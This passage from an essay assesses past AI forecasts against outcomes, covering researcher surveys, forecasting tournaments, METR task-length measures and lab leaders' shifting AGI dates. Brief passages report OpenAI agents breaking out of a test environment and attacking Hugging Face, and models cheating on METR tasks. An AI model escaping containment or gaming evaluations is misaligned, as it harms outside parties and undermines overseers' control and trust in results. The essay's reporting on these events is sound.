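Brooks picked his own questions, so we can't use his record to judge AI researchers as a group. In a survey, hundreds of people answer the same questions, including many who would never have made a public prediction. Several such surveys are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. About one in five (352 people) replied. Some gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within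 a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023) scored the first version of the questions six and a half years later. To allow for the year in the definition, he looked at what the researchers had expected to happen within five and a half years. Their median answers implied that about nine of the 32 tasks would be done by then, and he judged that ten had been. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The score would have worsened to about 0.27 if every horizon had been one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if every horizon had been divided by one and a half, so as a group they got the overall pace about right.

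The researchers were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Ten of the 32 milestones (31%) had happened, and someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known that rate in 2016. Three of the seven milestones that the researchers gave a 50% to 89% chance had happened, as had six of the 24 they thought less likely. Levermore's method made their forecasts look somewhat worse than they were, because he rounded probabilities down, counting a 40% chance as 10%.

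The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median dates with the years AI first did each task. By his count six milestones came early and six late, although by the dates in his own table at least seven were late. The early ones mostly involved language and code. AI could write simple Python programs in 2021, half as long after the survey as expected (a slip ratio of 0.5). Most of those still overdue in 2023 involved games or robots. AI had not beaten the best human players of Angry Birds by 2022, although the researchers had been 90% sure it would.

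### Asking again in 2022 and 2023

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different researchers. She kept all the milestones, including some that AI had already reached.

| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
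| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | by 2026 |

The 2022 researchers did badly on most of these. They expected AI to win at poker in 2027, though it had beaten champions three years before they answered. Perhaps they assumed the question meant something harder than what AI had already done. But Alexander points out that three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five other milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. Across the whole list, their guesses about which tasks would come soonest correlated only 0.1 to 0.2 with what happened.

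Between the two surveys, the median milestone's date moved three years later in six years, a drift rate of −0.5. Alexander suggests that many respondents have no model of how a task will be solved and choose a number to convey how hard it sounds, such as five to ten years for something moderately hard. On this view, the 2016 panel looked prescient largely because AI happened to improve quickly about six years later, which would also explain why the 2022 panel gave such similar horizons for tasks that were months away.

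His explanation works less well for mathematics. The 2022 panel was right to set its date for the Putnam contest, a notoriously hard exam for undergraduates, 24 years earlier than the 2016 panel's. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best student scored 90. For publishable theorems, the 2016 date has a slip ratio of about 0.2, one of the largest errors in any of these surveys for a result that came earlier than forecast.

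The third survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the expected dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, despite the release of ChatGPT. For 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey, the expected dates were still later than those given in 2016.

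Answers to the broadest question moved much further. Researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. When Grace and colleagues asked instead about automating every occupation, which seems to mean nearly the same thing, the dates were 2136, 2164 and 2116. The form of the question also mattered. In 2023, people who named a year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away on average, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. The wording alone therefore makes an average from such a survey uncertain by decades.

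In 2023 the researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch, and the same for AI fine-tuning a language model by itself (training it further for a particular use). As of late 2026, both milestones seem to be ahead of that forecast. Fine-tuning a small model is one of the problems in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and by the end of 2025 the best AI score on those tasks was above the human experts' baseline. By February 2026 the best models could also complete about half of the software tasks that take a person around 12 hours. It is harder to judge whether the physical milestones have been met, since a video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show that it folds laundry as well as the best humans.

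The 2023 survey also asked about solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. Researchers ranked this among the few tasks likely to take more than ten years. Three years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the early stages, so the milestone could still be considered open if it requires AI to work without any human help.

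### Superforecasters against specialists

Most of the surveyed researchers had never been scored as forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters with proven records. They made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of 172 in the tournament.

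Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to the actual outcomes. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
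| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were wrong. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but weaker than four independent surprises would be, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them.

Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast for that year was $4.50, and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the specialists 600,000.

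The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A correction based on the AI questions, adding a few years' progress to every superforecast, would have made the climate forecasts worse. The two climate technologies needed large factories and cheap electricity, while a laboratory could raise an AI test score by training a better model. Solid-state batteries and software differ in a similar way.

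Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules that require no knowledge of the subject: assume that nothing changes, or extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median seemed to beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Still, this is the third comparison, after the Tauri Group's forecasts and the energy-cost study, in which people failed to improve on a trend line.

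The organisers had hoped to find out whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, but they found no link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Some of the longer-term AI questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

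### One year ahead

Forecasts over a shorter period depend much less on guessing what new ideas will emerge. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 people who took part. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to be better than people at everything by 2030. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so the starting scores below include o3's results.

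| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

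The forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too cautious on two and slightly too optimistic on one, SWE-bench Verified. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 88.6% to 95.5% on that test for Anthropic's models by June 2026, so AI passed the forecast level no more than about six months late, a slip ratio of at most 1.5.

The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about test results. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct one, the forecasters' usual assumption of doubling or tripling would have given at most about $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Neither quantity has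 a steady trend that forecasters could extend, and revenue depends on customers as well as on models.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected it later. They could disagree by decades and still make similar one-year forecasts, because they mostly disagree about whether high test scores lead to machines that can do any job. We therefore can't use the accuracy of short-term forecasts to decide which of them to believe about 2035.

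AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to repeat the exercise for 2026. It closed in January, and the organisers can score it once the year is over. The project's staff, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, did well in the 2025 round, with one finishing 10th and another 16th. Their worst errors were expecting too much progress on software and machine-learning tasks.

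### METR's task-length measure

Test scores stop at 100%, so they are awkward for forecasts that cover several years. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives its results in hours instead. Its measure, the "time horizon", is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would take to do it. The time horizon is not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people.

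METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Then it gives each task to a model six times and fits a curve, which we can write as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^b)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how quickly its success rate falls on longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an h of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its task length at 80% success was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. These figures imply that b was about 0.8 and that GPT-5 would have completed roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

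A commenter in the same thread read the curve in *AI 2027* as predicting that AI would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. That was much too early, since METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. But this estimate was more than seven times GPT-5's figure nine months before, so task length had doubled about every three months.

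The measure has become less precise as models have improved. METR warns that its results above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate at 50% success was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

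These faults affect the lengths more than the dates based on them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times could make the lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if the length doubles every four to seven months, such an error moves a target date by about five to eight months.

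Even people who know the measure well have guessed too low. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised her forecast above that to allow for a possible acceleration. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. By early March, she thought her forecast was "much too conservative" (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

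Progress on these tasks may still be a poor guide to progress at work, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can mark the answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google published about real tasks done by their own staff's AI tools. He puts the best model in September 2026 at 26.7 hours at 80% success, a figure he converted from other test scores rather than one METR measured. For real research work, his figures amount to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses, but this and any error in his conversion would have to be enormous to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

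In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks than its earlier tests. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR's trend is therefore a more reliable guide to when AI will do a month of well-specified programming than to when it will choose a good research question.

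### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has regularly surveyed AI scientists, industry staff, economists and superforecasters since 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In an early round, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Alpöge's proof met that condition about a year after that round.

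The experts were right to think it more likely than not, but they seem to have expected a longer wait. A 60% chance over 15 years works out to about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year, and less in the first year if the experts thought it would rise as AI improved.

A forecast about programming was out of date even sooner. In late 2025, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The result is less dramatic than it sounds because there were only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. A reader of the report pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, although none had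 solved more than one.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey round from April and May 2026 that used METR's measure. The median expert expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, the experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, which brought the record close to the year-end forecast with more than seven months left.

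Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes. With a doubling time of four months, AI would have reached eight hours in October 2026, and at the slower long-run pace of about seven months, it would do so in early 2027. Mythos Preview may have been unusually far ahead of the trend, but even if we start from 1.5 hours in April 2026 and use the slower pace, AI would reach eight hours in September 2027. If Naam's reconstruction is right, AI has already passed eight hours. The experts' forecast of 2030 therefore looks at least two years too late, assuming that METR can still measure tasks of that length reliably.

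These three cases may make the panel look too cautious, because a forecast for 2030 or 2040 can already have proved too pessimistic, but we can't yet know whether one was too optimistic. The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expects it around 2050.

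## Dates set by AI laboratories and their leaders

The median expert on that panel expects AGI around 2050, but the heads of the leading AI companies mostly expect it by about 2030. They have used models that outsiders haven't seen, and they decide how much computing power goes into the next ones. They also need investors and recruits, who are easier to attract if AGI seems near.

Most of these dates haven't arrived, so few have a final slip ratio. Drift rates are already available, but several AI leaders have changed the milestone they were predicting.

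### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the company's internal goals on a livestream. Pachocki gave September 2026 as the target for "quite capable AI research interns" (transcript in OpenAI, 2025). Altman added in a post the next day that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Neither man sounded certain, and Altman said on the livestream, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before."

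On 6 September 2026 the company announced in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". By then the description had changed twice:

| Date | What the intern would do |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers, using a lot of computing power |
| March 2026 | Take on delegated tasks that would take a person a few days |
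| September 2026 | Carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

Pachocki gave the March wording in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). It is close to the September definition, so OpenAI did not invent an easier test at the last minute. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, reporting on the same interview, described an autonomous system that would handle small research problems "by itself". OpenAI has not shown that it has such a system, so by that description the March claim has a slip ratio of at least 1.3. By OpenAI's own definition, the company allowed 11 months and took just over ten, a ratio of 0.9.

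Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI alone decided what counted as success and whether it had succeeded. OpenAI mostly measured activity. By mid-August, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that its research staff worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this three days of "research output", but OpenAI had counted running time, not results. Each researcher who ran experiments was also running more of them than ever, though the company had much more computing power.

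OpenAI's figures on task success are more useful. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A task of "a few days" is several times longer. Naam's reconstruction from OpenAI's data also suggests that its agents could complete only about 12 minutes' worth of real research work with 80% reliability. The claim is therefore believable if an intern only has to finish a long task sometimes and with help, but much less so if it has to work unsupervised for a few days.

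### An automated researcher by March 2028

OpenAI's next target date has not moved since October 2025, so its drift rate is exactly −1, but its descriptions of the milestone have varied. Pachocki first described a "fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. In June 2026, he and Altman wrote that AI might do a significant fraction of the research alongside staff, and in September the company described an AI researcher that works under human supervision.

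If AI does half of OpenAI's research in March 2028 while staff choose the questions and correct the mistakes, OpenAI will have missed the goal it set in October 2025 but fulfilled the forecast it made in June 2026. It could also reasonably say it had met the September version. Altman said on the livestream that this goal was more useful than arguing about AGI because OpenAI could "define what that means". To judge whether OpenAI has met the goal, an outsider still needs a single definition published before the deadline.

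TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) had "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028" in its headline, although Altman had just called AGI a "hugely overloaded" term and declined to give a date for it. The article also treated the planned AI intern as a product for the public, whereas Altman and Pachocki had presented both dates as goals for OpenAI's own research.

OpenAI could also miss the date on purpose. In the summer of 2026, its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Kahn reports that Pachocki now expects the level of confidence in monitoring to limit progress, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. If a long safety pause delays the researcher, it would be fair to void the claim, as with the 1976 fusion plan, but a scorer should check how much of the delay the pause caused.

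Restricting work on an AI model may delay research by less time than the restriction lasts. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

In July 2023 OpenAI also set a date for safety research, giving itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 it disbanded the team responsible, after both its leaders had resigned. The four years end in July 2027, and in September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to hand over AI research to AI safely. OpenAI looks very unlikely to meet this date, even though it has kept its date for the automated researcher.

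### Altman on agents and AGI

In January 2025 Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) changed "may" to "will" in its first sentence. Altman's version can hardly be wrong, while whether NDTV's came true depends on whose workforce one looks at.

In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport judged that AI had not joined the workforce that year. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had given filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of what AI agents would do, but general assistants of that kind struggled to find users in 2025. Programming agents did much better. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, after its use had grown tenfold in three months.

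The second half of Altman's claim, about changing what companies produce, was less accurate. Even at OpenAI, one of the companies best placed to use agents, the median researcher made only modest use of them at the start of 2026. The agents' total running time did not exceed the staff's working hours until about June. If that counts as joining the workforce, the slip ratio for OpenAI is 1.5.

Altman's dates for AGI are looser. In a late 2024 interview quoted by VentureBeat (2025), he said AGI would "probably" come during the current president's term, which ends in January 2029. According to TIME, OpenAI had traditionally defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Altman has since moved away from the term, so he could treat almost any result in 2029 as consistent with his forecast.

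Altman had also written in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days is about five and a half years, and nine thousand is nearly 25. In January 2025, however, he told people to cut their expectations a hundredfold when rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI (Fortune, 2025).

One of his forecasts was too cautious. On the October 2025 livestream, he thought AI could plausibly begin to make small discoveries in 2026 and "medium or maybe even larger" ones by 2028. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. If a discovery made with human guidance counts, the slip ratio for the larger milestone is between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year.

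### Anthropic: educated humans, geniuses and code

In August 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in "two or three years" a model might seem like a generally well-educated human, even to someone who talked to it for an hour. By August 2026, the end of that range, chatbots could probably pass that test, at least in a typed conversation with someone who wasn't trying to catch them out, so the claim arguably came true on time.

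In February 2025 Amodei gave a different forecast. He said AI would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Critics complained that human-level AI had been two or three years away in 2023 and still was. If both forecasts were about the same thing, the drift rate between them was about −0.1, nearly as bad as in the joke about fusion. Amodei's defenders reply that talking like an educated person is much easier than doing original science. His 2023 wording supports them, since he said then that the answer "depends on the thresholds".

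Amodei's later dates are easier to compare because he has kept the same definition. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself for days or weeks, and can be run by its developer in millions of copies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. The later end of his early estimate moved by only about a month, from the end of 2027 to January 2028. The claim is unresolved, though the Riemann proof suggests that AI has come close to this level in mathematics.

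On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in a year. He didn't say whose code he meant. That October he said the 90% prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. For those companies, the slip ratio (the time taken divided by the six months he allowed) is at most 1.2.

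Most listeners probably took his claim to be about programmers in general, and read that way it was wrong. In February 2026 Google's finance chief said that agents wrote about half of Google's code, and few large employers had better access to AI. Even if the 90% figure were true, it would be a poor measure of how much of the work AI was doing. A programmer who spends the day choosing what to build and checking the result may type almost none of the code. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own statistics, because people spend more of their time on the tasks AI can't do as it takes over the rest.

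### Google DeepMind: a moving date and a fixed one

Over the past two years, Demis Hassabis has moved his date for AGI further than any other laboratory leader. In March 2025 he expected it in five to ten years. In 2026 he shortened his forecast from three to five years to two to three years, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

| Date of claim | Stated horizon | Target date |
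|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 5–10 years | 2030–2035 |
| April 2026 | "Very likely" within 5 years | by April 2031 |
| June 2026 | 3–5 years, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | 2–3 years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

Between his first and last claims, 19 months apart, the latest date in his range moved more than five years earlier, a drift rate of −4.4. The earliest date moved much less, with a drift rate of −1.9. If AGI arrives in October 2029, his 2025 forecast will have a slip ratio between 0.5 and 0.9.

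He had good reason to change his mind, because the length of software tasks that AI could complete rose more than sevenfold between August 2025 and May 2026. A financial motive seems less likely than at a start-up, but it is still possible, since Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. The same report cites Isomorphic's work as one reason for his shorter timeline, which is odd because the company's first human trial was running a year late.

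Hassabis defines AGI strictly. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and describes his "Einstein Test". Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system that could automate most office work might still fail this test. Hassabis's forecast is therefore bolder than an equally early date from someone who means only that AI could do most jobs.

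DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has hardly changed his forecast for AGI. In 2009 he published a probability curve in which the most likely date was in the mid-2020s and the average was about 2028, according to AIgazine. In December 2025 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%.

Over 16 years this looks like a drift rate of −1, which would be remarkable for a forecast made 18 years ahead, but Legg now distinguishes two milestones. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI would also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories or symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years later. If his 2009 forecast was about full AGI, the date has moved from 2028 to between 2031 and 2034, and the drift rate is between −0.6 and −0.8, which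 is still much better than ITER's.

Legg's record also gets attention partly because his date now looks plausible. Many people made forecasts in 2009, and few journalists look up the people who predicted 2015 or 2100.

### Musk's yearly dates

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has given many dates for AI smarter than any human.

| Date of claim | What Musk expected | Latest target date | Slip ratio in December 2026 |
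|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | July 2025 | at least 1.3 |
| July 2023 | Superintelligence in five or six years | July 2029 | not yet due |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human "next year" | end of 2025 | at least 1.5 |
| June 2025 | Superintelligence that year, or the next "for sure" | end of 2026 | due this month |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human that year, or the next at the latest | end of 2027 | not yet due |

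When Musk makes predictions about AI, he usually means that it will be better than any person at anything. Someone could argue that his latest prediction is coming true, because in 2026 AI surpassed nearly everyone at proving theorems, but METR's staff found in November that models still graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

Between July 2023 and March 2024, he moved the latest date three and a half years earlier. Since then, he has moved it two years later, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, in less than two years, so the drift rate is slightly above zero. His dates for driverless cars slipped in much the same way.

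### The drift rates compared

The main figures below use the latest date that fits each speaker's words. The last column shows how much the result depends on how those words are interpreted.

| Speaker and milestone | First claim | Later claim | Drift rate | On another reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, automated researcher | October 2025 | September 2026 | −1 | None, if the milestone became easier |
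| Amodei, powerful AI | February 2025 | January 2026 | −0.9 | −0.4, starting from his 2023 claim |
| Hassabis, AGI | March 2025 | October 2026 | −4.4 | −1.9, using his earliest dates |
| Legg, AGI | 2009 | December 2025 | −1 | −0.6 to −0.8, for full AGI |
| Musk, AI smarter than any human | March 2024 | January 2026 | +0.1 | −0.5, using the date he thought likelier |

Some critics say we should ignore company heads' predictions about AI, much as we would ignore a tobacco executive's views on smoking. If these dates were only a way to raise money, we might expect company heads to keep predicting AGI the same number of years away, close enough to attract investors. Musk's dates fit that pattern, but Legg's and Hassabis's don't. The critics have a better example in the October 2025 livestream, where OpenAI announced its research goals in the same hour as a corporate restructuring and $1.4 trillion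 of planned spending on data centres. That spending would be hard to justify if AI were going to improve slowly. But a company would naturally present its goals and spending plans together, so the timing doesn't show that Altman and Pachocki doubted their dates.

Some of the dates have not changed, but that is also limited reason to trust them. OpenAI set its 2028 target little more than a year ago, and Amodei made his two claims less than a year apart. NIO and QuantumScape each left a launch date unchanged for a while and then missed it.

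### Two forecasts by former OpenAI staff

Company leaders usually give a date without saying what should happen before then. Two longer forecasts also predicted earlier events, so people could begin grading them within a year or two.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI, meaning models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Two years later, a reviewer who keeps a running scorecard graded eight of the essay's main predictions. The reviewer judged three to be on track, one wrong, two open (including AGI by 2027) and two too far off to grade. The predictions on track were that models would overtake college graduates at office work by 2025 or 2026, that computing power and algorithms would improve at a steady pace, and that companies would spend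 enormous sums on data centres.

The forecast the reviewer graded "wrong" was Aschenbrenner's expectation that models with freely downloadable weights would fall far behind. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the leading American models. One reader objected that open models were far behind the best ones, and that investors clearly expected proprietary models to keep an advantage. The reviewer answered that the essay's plan to keep AI secrets from China made sense only if the lead lasted. The reviewer drafted the grades with substantial help from Claude, an AI model.

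Aschenbrenner also expected AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March the most generous estimate was $60 billion. But AI revenue had been growing two- to fourfold a year, and at that pace even a large shortfall can mean a delay of only a few months. If revenue tripled each year, it would have gone from $60 billion to $100 billion by around September, a slip ratio of about 1.1. Starting from a stricter estimate of $45 billion, the ratio would be about 1.25.

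The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates all programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In early 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities, such as test scores, revenue and computing power, had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

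A pace of 65% means a slip ratio of about 1.5, since progress at 65% of the predicted speed takes about one and a half times as long. The writers averaged within each category first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Treating all 15 equally instead gives a median pace of 84%, or a slip ratio of 1.2. At the 65% pace, AI would go from automating programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The writers thought that growth in computing power and staff would slow, so they moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

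Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 also held up, but some were easy to get right. The writers admit that their account of how companies train models was already true when they published it. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later put the gap between American companies at zero to two months. Readers pointed out that the scenario's claims about safety are harder to check. A test score can show that a model is less capable than predicted, but it is very hard to tell whether a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intended, until something goes wrong.

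The scenario's title gives an earlier date than its writers expected. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of programming was 2029, and his co-writer Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both had moved their dates later during 2025, whereas Hassabis moved his earlier over the following months.

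## Does the length of the horizon predict reliability?

AI company leaders now give dates two to five years ahead, while the pioneers of fusion and AI often gave dates 20 years ahead. A nearer date seems more reliable because less can go wrong in two years than in 20. If nearer dates are more reliable, they should be met more often than distant ones, even among projects at the same stage.

### Sixty-four dated claims

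The table sorts 64 dated claims from the fusion, battery, drug and AI histories above. A claim counts as on time if its slip ratio is between 0.7 and 1.3, the margin the Tauri Group used. The table uses the latest date if the speaker gave a range, and the meaning more favorable to the speaker if the wording is ambiguous. It leaves out surveys, price forecasts, probabilities and "no earlier than" claims.

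| Stated horizon | Early | On time | Arrived late | Overdue or abandoned | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Over 1 and under 4 years | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 to 7 years | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 8 to 14 years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 years or more | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

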